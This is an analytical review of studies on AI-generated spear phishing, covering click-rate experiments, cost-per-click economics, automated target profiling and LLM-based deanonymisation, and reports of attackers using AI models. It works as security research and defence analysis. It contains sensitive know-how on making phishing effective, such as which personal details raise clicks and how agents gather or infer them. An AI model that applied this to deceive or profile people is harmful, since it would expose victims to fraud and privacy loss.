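Supervisors clicked almost twice as often as others on the eclipse email and hardly ever on the job offer, so greater caution alone can't explain the difference. The reason may be that casual remote work suits a student assistant better than a manager with a full-time job. This is not proof, because the groups also differ in age and in how closely they follow university news. But it suggests that a pretext works partly because it fits the reader, and that an attacker can get more clicks by sending each pretext to the right people, without changing the text.

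Some of that match is luck. A few people told Bethany and colleagues that they had discussed professional development with their supervisor on the day the email arrived. In an experiment by Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (summary reproduced in Schneier, 2017, *Spear Phishing Attacks*), more than 1,200 students received a link to party pictures from a person who did not exist. Among those who got it by email, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% of those who got it on Facebook. When asked why they had clicked, 27% said the message fitted their expectations, and 16% thought they might know the sender. Someone who sends a common pretext to enough people will reach some whose situation it happens to fit, without knowing anything about them.

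### When did the writer make a difference?

In the eclipse scenario, GPT-4's email outperformed the professional's. Of the recipients, 10.3% clicked and 4.2% gave data, compared with 6.7% and 2.5% for the professional's email. Both differences were statistically significant. Among people who opened the emails, 26% clicked in GPT-4's and 18% in the professional's, so GPT-4's advantage did not come only from getting more people to open the email.

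The eclipse result counts against any claim that the writing no longer matters. The two emails had the same pretext, the same kind of sender and no personal information, yet one did about 50% better than the other. A gain of 3.7 percentage points matters to anyone who sends phishing in bulk. The average difference of 1.2 points is a little misleading because it combines this substantial effect with two that are close to zero. However, the comparison used only one email per writer, so the difference could be due to a lucky phrase, and GPT-4 might do worse than the other writer with new emails.

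In a small pilot study, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 volunteers who shared details about their job, their hobbies and a recent social media post. GPT-4 and cybersecurity students then wrote text messages from the same details. Each volunteer ranked 12 messages, half of them from GPT-4, and marked the point in the ranking above which they would have clicked.

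The volunteers would have clicked on an estimated 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students'. The difference was not statistically significant, and because the sample was small, the true effect could range from a slight disadvantage for GPT-4 to more than double the odds of a click. When the volunteers guessed which messages came from an AI, they were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

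The subject of the message had a clearer effect. The estimated click rate, based on what volunteers said they would do rather than on actual clicks, was 38% for messages about the volunteer's job, 19% for those about a hobby and 17% for those about a social media post. The writers had personal details in all three cases, so the type of information mattered as well as the amount. A credit union employee said one message looked just like the fraud alerts she saw at work. Other volunteers rejected messages that mentioned a colleague who did not exist or a task that was not theirs.

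A larger experiment points the other way. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human experts. They sent emails to 112 participants and reported click rates as ranges: 19–28% for control emails, 30–44% for emails by GPT-4, 69–79% for emails people wrote using a set of rules called the V-Triad, and 43–81% for emails that combined GPT-4 with the V-Triad.

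The experts wrote better prose, but they were also following a method for making an email fit, since one of the V-Triad's three principles is that a message should be compatible with the recipient's routines. Prose alone therefore doesn't explain why the writer seems to matter much more here than in the study by Bethany and colleagues. The wide range for the combined emails makes it hard to say whether GPT-4 could apply the method as well as the experts did. In a later study of 101 people, the team's automated emails matched those of human experts.

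So how well a message fits the recipient's situation depends partly on the writer and partly on the information. Two attackers may both know that Dana is handling the storage move, but one may think to mention the contractor's deposit while the other sends a vague note about "your project". A better model could help the second attacker without finding any new facts. Experiments like the one at the Texas researchers' university, where neither writer had personal facts to use, cannot detect this benefit.

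In 2025, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues reported the largest recent field study, in which they sent more than 71,000 simulated phishing emails across several organisations. In one company, more than 30% of those who opened an email written with the help of a language model visited the linked page. But the researchers had also used public information about the company, so the success could be due to the model, the information or the combination. Separating these effects requires comparing emails from the same model with and without facts about the recipient.

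## How much does information about the recipient add to AI-written phishing?

In the largest experiment on this question, people with public information online clicked on emails that AI models had personalised at between 1.5 and 2.1 times the rate for generic emails. The overall difference was larger, at 10.0% for personalised emails and about 4% for generic ones, but most of the generic emails went to people with no public information online, who clicked less in any case.

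### An experiment with 7,741 university employees

Czybik and colleagues worked with the security office of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany and presented their results at USENIX Security in August 2026. The recipients were researchers, administrators, technicians and students with university jobs. Because the experiment was part of the university's regular phishing training, everyone got a warning and some advice a week before the first emails went out.

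The researchers searched for public information about each employee, using only the person's email address. They found some for 4,010 people (51.8%). They found none for the other 3,731, who could therefore receive only generic emails.

For 3,310 of the people with public information, a chain of AI models condensed web pages into a profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented identities, and wrote an email. Most of these emails were about conferences, collaborations, seminars or university administration. The researchers used small open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and ran them on their own hardware. Better commercial models existed at the time, and today's are far better than those.

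A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personalised emails to another 100 people. The researcher used the same kind of web search and the same list of senders as the models, and had five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write each email.

Everyone else received one of two generic emails. GPT-4o wrote one, an invitation to a survey about the university's internal communication. The other was a human-written password-reset notice that the researchers adapted from an earlier training exercise.

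| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by the expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of emails delivered. The AI-personalised rate is 10.4% of emails delivered.

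Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74. That figure matches their data only if the expert's emails also count as personalised. *AI Goes Phishing*, the BIFOLD institute's own summary of the study, gives 2.4, the ratio of 10.0% to 4.1%.

### Comparing people who had public information

About 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without public information, while all the personalised ones went to people with it. This imbalance matters because people with public information were more ready to click. GPT-4o's survey invitation drew clicks from 6.8% of them, compared with 3.2% of people without public information. One possible reason is that the group without public information included more dormant accounts, since a smaller share of the emails sent to that group arrived.

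The researchers had anticipated this problem and sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information about them publicly available. The next table shows rates and ratios calculated from the paper's counts for those people. Czybik and colleagues do not report these ratios.

| Email (only people with public information) | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | How many times higher the AI-personalised rate is |
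|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 264 | 18 | 6.8% | 1.5 |
| Generic, written by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% | 2.1 |

The difference between 10.4% and 6.8% is about 1.85 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. GPT-4o's email got only 18 clicks, so the true ratio of the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below 1 to about 2.4. The difference between 10.4% and 4.9% is clearly significant, at about 2.9 standard errors. The two generic emails combined had a click rate of 5.9%. The 10.4% rate is about 1.8 times that, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.5.

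So the personalised emails very probably worked better, as the weak version of the bottleneck argument predicts, but the near-tripling is an overestimate. The correction would matter little to an attacker, because at three cents per email, a gain of 3.6 percentage points satisfies Herley's condition whenever a click is worth more than about 84 cents.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of information, because the emails also had different topics. An academic might click on a conference invitation that contains no personal details, and *Phishing in an Academic Community* found that changing the topic alone could almost double the click rate. Fourteen people who had clicked on AI-personalised emails later rated their reasons, and interest scored far higher than avoiding problems. The researchers would have needed to send some people a conference invitation without personal details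 to find out what those details added.

The password-reset notice may also have been a weak baseline. It closely resembled two training emails from 2024, in which 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients had clicked the link, so some staff may have recognised the pattern.

BIFOLD argues that the true effect of personalisation is probably larger than the measured one, because the models were simple and the recipients had received both training and a warning. The point about the models is reasonable, especially as GPT-4o, which wrote the generic email, is stronger than the models that wrote the personalised ones. The point about the warning is weaker, because a warning should reduce clicks on generic emails too. If it mainly reminded people about password resets, it would have made personalisation look more effective than it is.

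### What an expert did with the same sources

The expert's emails got 2.3 times the click rate of the models' personalised emails. The expert's sample of 99 emails is small, but the plausible range for their click rate, roughly 17% to 34%, is well above the models' 10.4%. The bigger uncertainty is that one person wrote all 99. Another phishing specialist might have done much better or worse, and an ordinary criminal might not have beaten the models.

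This result fits poorly with the moderate version of the bottleneck argument, which holds that more context adds more harm than more capability does. AI emails with personal information did about four to five percentage points better than those without it. Replacing the models with an expert who used the same sources added almost 14 points. An attacker with these models and the public facts would have gained more from a better writer than he had from the facts.

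The evidence fits the strong version better, since that version concerns attackers who know nothing about the victim. Among people about whom public information was available, GPT-4o's generic email and the human-written one did not differ significantly. But the comparison used only one email of each kind, and Bethany and colleagues found a clear difference between two writers in their eclipse scenario.

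Although the expert and the model drew on the same sources, the expert could read the web pages themselves, while the model that wrote the emails saw only a profile that other models had produced from them. After reviewing the emails, Czybik and colleagues identified the quality of these profiles as the main limitation. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, but the researchers did not measure whether the better profiles led to more clicks.

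Some of the expert's advantage may therefore have come from choosing better facts rather than from writing better prose. This is still a difference in capability, because the expert and the model could both have found those facts. A stronger model might close much of the gap without new sources.

### Why did people with the longest profiles click least?

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups of similar size, by the length of the profile the models had written. The people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others, which suggests that more information doesn't always make phishing more effective.

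The right-hand column of this table pools the two generic emails, which is again a recalculation from the paper's counts.

| Length of profile | Clicked on AI-personalised email | Clicked on generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

For people with short profiles, personalisation more than doubled the click rate. For people with long ones, it made almost no difference.

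The researchers think the models diluted the information in long profiles. In their account, a model repeated the facts when it had only a few, but paraphrased and generalised when it had many, so fewer concrete details reached the reader. To test this, they compared the most frequent words in each profile with those in the email. They found little or no overlap in 70% of the emails based on long profiles, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

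Those differences are in the expected direction, but they look too small to halve the click rate. The researchers also measured the share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email. The median was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the rest.

People with long profiles clicked on the generic emails as often as people with short ones did, so there is no sign that they are more careful in general, although ten clicks in each group is very little evidence. They could still be wary of one kind of email. Someone with a long public record is probably a senior academic, who may get unsolicited conference invitations every week and delete them by habit. The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers couldn't assign profile length at random.

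A long profile also doesn't necessarily contain more accurate information. The models sometimes mixed up people with similar names, and more text leaves more room for such errors. Even a "short" profile could have up to 476 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or very roughly 350 English words. The result therefore suggests that adding facts beyond the first few brought no further benefit with these models, but it isn't evidence against the value of those first few.

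*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found a similar loss of detail in emails generated from the public Instagram posts of 200 people. The researchers used five models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and did not send the emails to anyone. A person's posts contained eight or nine distinct names of people, organisations, places and the like, while the emails contained 17 to 50, most of them made up. Each email included only one or two real details about the person, partly because the researchers designed each one around a single piece of context.

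Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues recruited 70 people to judge a sample of the emails. Despite the invented details, the judges rated the AI emails less suspicious on average (2.75 on a five-point scale) than real phishing emails (4.44) or harmless business emails (3.11). But none of the judges was the intended recipient, so they couldn't tell which details were false.

### Which details helped, and which backfired?

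In the survey by Francia and colleagues, 180 American workers supplied details about themselves and then rated emails that GPT-4o wrote using those details. GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each worker, two at each of the four levels of information. A few requests failed, leaving 1,436 ratings.

| Information GPT-4o received | Average convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
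| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the last level clearly increased the intention to click. Compared with emails that used only the recipient's employer, it multiplied a given person's odds of intending to click by 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.4). For each of the two middle levels, the estimated odds ratio was about 1.4, and the confidence interval included 1, which means no effect.

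This pattern is inconvenient for an attacker because employers and job titles are often public, while a coworker's involvement in a particular project is more likely to be internal information. The experiment can't show whether the coworker or the project mattered more, because GPT-4o always received both.

How the email used the coworker also seems to have mattered. At the top level, 300 of the 358 emails came from a named person who mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would click on 47.3% of these. The paper's percentages imply that they would have clicked on only 12 of the other 58 (21%), which came from a department or from someone who did not mention the coworker. That is a lower rate than for emails that used only the employer's name. The same facts were available for both sets of emails, but GPT-4o chose the sender itself, so the sets may have differed in other ways.

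Francia and colleagues also asked participants what made their highest- and lowest-rated emails convincing or suspicious. They cited details about themselves and their work 329 times, 109 of them (33%) as a reason for doubt. One participant pointed out that their workplace had no events coordination team. The participants had supplied accurate information, but GPT-4o made such mistakes because it invented the rest of the story.

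A message with few details gives the reader less to check. GPT-4o wrote one email about a staff benefits portal using only the name of the recipient's employer, and the participant who received it gave it the maximum score of 100. The same participant gave 90 to an email that also used their name and job title.

Personal details also affected how people responded when they weren't fooled, which a click rate does not capture. Among responses other than opening the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personalisation to 28% at the highest, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, a security team would hear about fewer of the most personalised attacks and have less chance to warn others.

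The survey measures how much personal information helps an attacker who already has it, because participants supplied details that a real attacker would have to find. They had also typed in a coworker's name shortly before seeing it in the emails, whereas a real target would come across it unexpectedly. The survey included no genuine emails, so it can't show whether personal details help phishing pass for ordinary work email. Participants' stated intentions to click also look far too high. They said they would open the link in nearly a third of their ratings of the least personalised emails, several times the click rate for generic emails in Braunschweig.

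### Tests with other models

A stronger model might make better use of the same facts. In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni tested a fully automated system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This model is also less capable than today's best, but more capable than the small ones used in Braunschweig. Eight of the 28 students who received a personalised email clicked (29%), compared with one of the 27 who received a generic one (4%).

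This nearly eightfold difference does not reliably measure the effect of information. The students who got personalised emails had volunteered through courses on cybersecurity and machine learning, and they knew the system might contact them. The others came from a list held by the university's IT department and got their email about three weeks later. The volunteers might have been more suspicious or more curious than usual.

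Comparisons among the 28 volunteers avoid that problem because the same model wrote to all of them. Seven of the 14 people whose email matched something on their social media clicked, compared with one of the 14 whose email had an irrelevant or generic topic. Eight of the 23 people addressed by the right name clicked, and none of the five addressed by a wrong name did. Two people wrote back to correct a mistake, one about their name and the other about a supposed interest.

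Maroni concludes that the correct name is essential. That is plausible, but five people are too few to establish it. Even if the name made no difference, there would be about a 16% chance that a random five of these 28 people included nobody who clicked. The result for topics is harder to explain by chance, but it may partly reflect differences between the students, because the system could more easily find a relevant topic for those who shared a lot online.

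Brachten (2025), in a thesis at Utrecht University, compared models more directly. In a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm, GPT-4o and its smaller, cheaper version, GPT-4o-mini, personalised the emails. Results did not differ significantly between the two models, although the AI-personalised emails as a whole did better than generic ones from earlier campaigns. This fits the moderate version of the bottleneck argument. However, the two models belong to the same generation and can both write a fluent email, so the test covers only a small difference in capability.

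Brachten also found that emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. This fits the results for long profiles in Braunschweig better than the survey by Francia and colleagues, where emails based only on the employer did worst. The type of detail may explain the discrepancy. Brachten used demographic and occupational data, and in the survey, job titles and responsibilities brought no clear gain either, while adding the coworker and the project did.

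The expert's large lead in Braunschweig may not hold against stronger models. Heiding and colleagues reported the same click rate, 54%, for their automated emails and for those of human experts. SecurityWeek describes tests by Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. They compared AI-generated spear phishing with that of professional "red teams", specialists who attack organisations with their permission. The AI was 31% less effective than the red teams at getting people to click in 2023, but 24% more effective by March 2025.

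If the specialists performed equally well throughout, the AI's click rate rose by about 80% in that time. This would be a large gain from capability if the AI had the same information about its targets in both years. But the system could have produced the same improvement by getting better at finding facts about people.

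## Can AI systems gather the missing information themselves?

AI systems can already collect much of what is public about a person, often for a few cents. This is the main objection to the bottleneck argument. If a capable model can find Ruth's name, Dana's job and the storage project by itself, the attacker doesn't need to supply any context, and the bottleneck is the model's capability.

The objection is most convincing for people with a large public record. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, chose an easy case, the more than 600 British Members of Parliament elected in 2019. GPT-4 wrote a program to collect their Wikipedia pages, GPT-3.5 condensed the pages into biographies, and the models then wrote a tailored email to each MP, for a fraction of a cent each. GPT-3.5's sample emails were rather vague, while GPT-4's used the MP's career and family background.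 Hazell sent none of the emails, so it is unknown whether they would have fooled anyone.

Hazell used Herley's distinction between scalable and targeted attacks to argue that cheaper personalisation would make many more people worth attacking. But Dana has no Wikipedia page, so a system that targets her must first find out who she is.

### A system that researches its own targets

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that both researched its targets and wrote the phishing emails. A journal published an expanded version in 2026, but the experiment used models from 2024, which are far behind today's.

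The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and asked for their affiliation and field of work. For two of the four groups, GPT-4o then searched the web for information about each person, typically reading two to five sources before it wrote a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write an email. In one of these two groups, the researchers could correct the profile or the email before sending it.

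The counts and 95% ranges in this table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated, with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The researchers judged 88% of the profiles to be accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described somebody else. According to the review *LLM agents security duality* (2026), another automated system, a group of web-browsing agents built by Kim and colleagues, collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%. Contact details help an attacker reach someone, but they do little to help tailor a pretext to that person.

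The 88% probably overstates how well the system would do with most employees. Heiding and colleagues note that knowing each participant's affiliation and field made it easy to find the right person, even when the name was common. The participants were also mostly students and researchers, whose projects and collaborators are often public, while for someone like Dana these facts are usually internal. Even at the university in Braunschweig, a simpler search that started from email addresses found nothing about nearly half the employees.

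### Did the research cause the clicks?

The gap between 12% and 54% doesn't measure the value of information about the recipient, because the emails differed in several ways. The control email was a generic invitation to a research workshop, which the researchers had adapted from real spam and toned down until email programs accepted it. The automated emails had personal facts, better prose, a topic chosen for the recipient and instructions based on established persuasion techniques. Any of these could have raised the click rate. To isolate the effect of the facts, the researchers would have needed to send another group emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with the same instructions but no profile.

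Recipients in the human-expert group all received essentially the same email, in which a supposed researcher at a well-known university invited them to join a cross-disciplinary project. The experts added each recipient's name but did no individual research. They relied on knowing that the recipients were students and researchers.

The expert-written email drew clicks at the same rate as the automated emails, which were based on individual profiles. If the result is reliable, a skilled writer who knew the audience did as well as a model with information about each person. However, the groups were so small that the true click rate of the automated emails could plausibly be 27 percentage points above or below that of the expert-written email.

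A formatting error adds to the uncertainty. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over several lines of text, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 who received the email as intended, five clicked (38%). The difference could easily be chance, but it makes the overall click rate of 54% an unreliable benchmark for human skill.

Participants' explanations give some support to the idea that personal facts mattered. About 40% of those in the two AI groups said personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. But people don't always know why they clicked, and some answered about a week later.

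Heiding and colleagues also point out that the expert email would probably do badly with a more varied audience. An invitation to a research project can suit a whole group of academics, but no single pretext is likely to suit the museum's curator, its night guard and Dana. An automated system can look for a different pretext for each of them. This experiment could hardly show that advantage, because its participants were fairly similar.

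### What does a click cost?

To see how much labour the system saved, two of the researchers did its work by hand for four people. They spent about 23 minutes per person on research and another ten on writing, or roughly 34 minutes in all. Checking and correcting the system's output took an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds. Without human checks, each email cost about four cents in model fees.

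The click rates for emails with human checks and fully automated emails differed by only two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, the checks raised the cost per click from seven cents to about $2.80.

The experiment in Braunschweig is better for comparing a machine with a person, because the expert there researched each recipient individually. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of 4,010 emails at about $120, or three cents per email. Web searches accounted for $20, and the rest is their estimate for renting a processor. Their expert needed seven minutes per email, and the cost of that time depends on the wage. The next table uses the two wages that Heiding and colleagues assume, $34.55 for an attacker in the United States and $2.25 as a global average.

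| Who personalises the email | Cost per email | Cost per click | Personalising pays if a click is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI models | $0.03 | $0.30 | $0.84 |
| Expert at $2.25 an hour | $0.26 | $1.09 | $1.51 |
| Expert at $34.55 an hour | $4.03 | $16.80 | $23 |

The cost per click is the cost per email divided by the share of people who clicked, about 10% for the models and 24% for the expert. The last column applies Herley's condition, with GPT-4o's generic email as the alternative. For example, the expert's click rate was 17.4 percentage points higher than that email's, so spending $4.03 per person on research pays only if a click brings in more than about $23 ($4.03 ÷ 0.174).

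The value of a click is far less certain. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful attack earns $136, a figure from industry estimates. For the share of clicks that lead to money, they borrow rates from online marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%, which would make a click worth about $3.20. At that value, personalisation would be profitable when done by AI or by an expert on the lower wage, but the American expert would lose money. At the lowest rate they consider, 0.6%, a click would be worth 82 cents, and even AI personalisation would not quite cover its cost.

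So automation does most to expose people whose accounts were worth too little for an attacker with a decent wage to target. It changes less for Dana. Even if only one click in 1,000 led to the theft of her $40,000 deposit, a click from her would be worth $40 on average. At that value, hiring the American expert would be profitable, and more so than using the small models. The expert's click rate was almost 14 percentage points higher than theirs for about $4 more, so the expert is the better choice whenever a click is worth more than $29.

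The three cents also exclude the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours, worth $16,120. If an attacker spent that much and sent only 3,310 personalised emails, as in the Braunschweig experiment, the system would cost almost $5 per email, more than seven minutes of the expert's time. It would have to write about 9,800 emails before its cost per click fell below the American expert's. But attackers can reuse a system or copy someone else's, and a current coding model would probably cut the 260 hours considerably.

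In practice, the objection is largely right about public context. For an attacker who writes to thousands of people, finding public facts now costs so little that it hardly limits the choice of victims. Both experiments also used models that are weak by today's standards, so automated research has probably improved since.

### Deducing what people have not stated

Someone might mention their city in one forum post, their profession in another and a former employer in a third. An investigator could combine these clues to identify the author, but it would take hours.

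In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could automatically identify people from anonymized information. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn page, and used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the information about them. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user from the remaining details. It named 251 people and was right about 226, or 67% of all the users and 90% of those it named. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

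People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and the researchers warn that they are easier to identify than most users. A smaller test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published with some details removed. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to check these matches by hand and could not fully confirm them.

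An AI system can also start with a known person and look for their anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues built a second system that used GPT-5.2 and other models to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts in a pool of about 89,000. When they tuned it so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

The system was much better at matching people who had written more. In a test on Reddit film discussions, it had to match two halves of the same person's posts. With 90% of its answers correct, it matched 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

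Suppose Dana posts under a pseudonym in a forum for bookkeepers, where she complains about the "CSM" deposit and mentions that nobody countersigns her payments. These facts are public, but an attacker can't use them against her without knowing that she wrote them. If a model links the account to her, the attacker can get information from public posts that seemed to be available only inside her workplace.

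According to Lermen and colleagues, the models used the same clues that a skilled investigator would recognise, and their advantage was lower cost. Even so, $1 to $4 per person is at least 30 times what the Braunschweig team paid for a whole email. If the extra facts raised the chance of success by ten percentage points, finding them would be profitable only when a success was worth more than $10 to $40. Nobody has tested whether the extra facts would raise the chance of success at all, because Lermen and colleagues sent no messages.

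Social media reveals personal details more directly. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues collected 3,268 public posts from the 200 Instagram accounts in their study and had GPT-4o describe the pictures. Models then used the captions and descriptions to infer each person's interests, relationships, mood and recent activities. Writing an email from this material cost less than half a cent.

The researchers conclude that 10 to 15 posts are enough for an attacker, because later posts added little new information by their main measure. But that measure is based on the variety of words in the posts, not on whether they contain the one fact that would make a message convincing. New names of people, places and organisations kept appearing at about 0.6 per post, with no sign of running out, so the name of a close colleague might first appear in the fortieth post.

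### Can a model make up what it doesn't know?

Attackers would not need to search for or infer real details about a victim if invented ones worked as well. In the study of Instagram users, the judges found AI-written emails less suspicious when they seemed more personal, but the judges were outsiders and could not spot the invented details.

Chen and colleagues conclude from their review that models can fabricate a plausible victim profile when real information is missing, and that emails based on such profiles can be harder for some automated detectors to catch. They found no evidence on whether invented context gets people to act as often as real context does. They call for an experiment comparing emails that use no information about the target, invented information, or real information.

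If invented context worked as well as real context, a good model could replace research on the victim, and the strong version of the bottleneck argument would be false. If invented context did no better than none, a lack of real facts would still limit attackers whenever search failed to find them.

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from studies with other aims. It suggests that the answer depends on what the model invents. All the senders in Braunschweig were fictitious, and so was the research project in the expert email that drew clicks from 54% of its recipients. Recipients can't easily tell whether a stranger's conference exists, but they know their own workplace, and in the survey by Francia and colleagues people spotted departments and duties that GPT-4o had made up. Invented details may therefore work well in an email from a stranger but poorly in a payment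 request under Ruth's name, because that request depends on details Dana knows better than the attacker.

An attacker who writes to many people can tolerate some wrong guesses. In the invented figures used earlier for complements, a strong model succeeds 2% of the time with little context and 12% of the time with a lot. Suppose a wrong guess about the recipient's current project lowers the rate to 1%, while a right one raises it to 12%. Guessing then beats a generic email if the model is right more than one time in 11. A model might guess a common event such as an annual audit that often, but it is unlikely to do so for the name of a storage project at one museum.

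### What public search does not reach

However good the model is, a public search probably won't find the abbreviation "CSM", the rule that lets Dana pay a deposit without a second signature, or the message in which the contractor promised an invoice by Friday. A model might guess the approval rule from general knowledge of small organisations, but it has no basis for guessing the other two. The bottleneck argument is strongest for these facts.

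An AI system can try to get internal facts by asking people for them. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which language models held personalised phone conversations in real time. About half the people the models called disclosed sensitive information, including a third who did so despite a clear warning. A caller may want only the name of a project or of the person who approves invoices, which seems much less sensitive than a password.

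The other way is to break into a mailbox, which may contain the jargon, the approval routine and the live conversation. The attackers whom Ho and colleagues studied made little use of such material. But a language model can summarise thousands of messages quickly, so the main obstacle is now getting into the first mailbox.

The first mailbox an attacker breaks into does not have to be Dana's or Ruth's. Suppose the museum has 20 employees, and each has a 2% chance of giving up their password to a generic email and a 5% chance of giving it up to one based on public facts. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 33% with generic emails and 64% with personalised ones. At an organisation with 200 employees, it is 98% even with generic emails. An attacker could thus use low-effort messages to obtain the internal context for a much more convincing one.

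This calculation is too pessimistic in some respects, because filters stop many messages, a password alone may not open the account, and the night guard's mailbox may contain nothing about invoices. But it shows why internal context isn't safe just because it isn't on the web. In a larger organisation, more people have some of that context in their mailboxes, and it is more likely that one of them will make a mistake.

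No one has yet measured how much a model could gain from the contents of a mailbox. In the university experiment by Bethany and colleagues, the emails came from an internal address, but GPT-4 had no access to anyone's correspondence. To measure this gain, researchers would have to send two sets of emails from the same internal address and give the model real correspondence for only one set.

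## What do real attackers use AI for, and where do they get their information?

Attackers use AI to research people and to write to them. State-backed groups in particular put effort into learning about their targets, as the bottleneck argument predicts. But attackers often seem to use what they learn to decide whom to contact, and many criminals succeed knowing very little about their victims.

### What research costs in a large attack

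*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some attackers wanted help understanding a public database of an organisation's staff, and others wanted more persuasive messages for business email compromise. The researchers used these records, along with other data on past attacks, to choose seven types of attack to study, including phishing.

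The records did not include the cost of each stage of an attack, so the researchers asked ten security experts at Google to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, such as the WannaCry ransomware and the data breach at the retailer Target. The experts assumed that a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers valued that person's time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

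| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponisation (preparing malware or other tools) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation (using a weakness to get in) | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Remote control of the hacked systems | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
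| Final goal, such as stealing data | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in about half of the attacks and cost a little more than a month of the specialist's salary. Preparing the tools cost more than four times as much. The average for the last stage is high because of the SolarWinds espionage campaign, and falls to $16,500 without it.

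These numbers are only loosely relevant to phishing. The experts looked at sabotage, ransomware, espionage and large data breaches, where reconnaissance includes studying computer networks as well as people. A thief who wants Dana to pay a false invoice needs no malware, so researching her would probably take a larger share of a much smaller budget.

The researchers also use "bottleneck" in a different sense from the bottleneck argument. A stage can take 19% of the budget without limiting the attack if the attacker can afford it, as the attackers in these 13 cases evidently could.

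The DeepMind team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental on 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11 of them, and its success rate on information gathering was about 11%. The model is far behind today's best, so we can infer little about current models from these results. Even the 2024 system built by Heiding and colleagues produced accurate profiles of most of its targets, although profiling a student is easier than mapping a defended network.

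### Who uses AI to research people?

Many of the clearest examples come from state-backed hackers. The February edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes several groups that used Google's Gemini models for research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers in its cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no such activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

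| Group and suspected origin | What it researched with AI | What the company saw next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6418, unknown | Email addresses and credentials for particular accounts | Phishing sent to all of those accounts | Google |
| TEMP.Hex, China | Particular people, including some in Pakistan, and separatist organisations | A campaign against similar targets in Pakistan, with no direct link to the research | Google |
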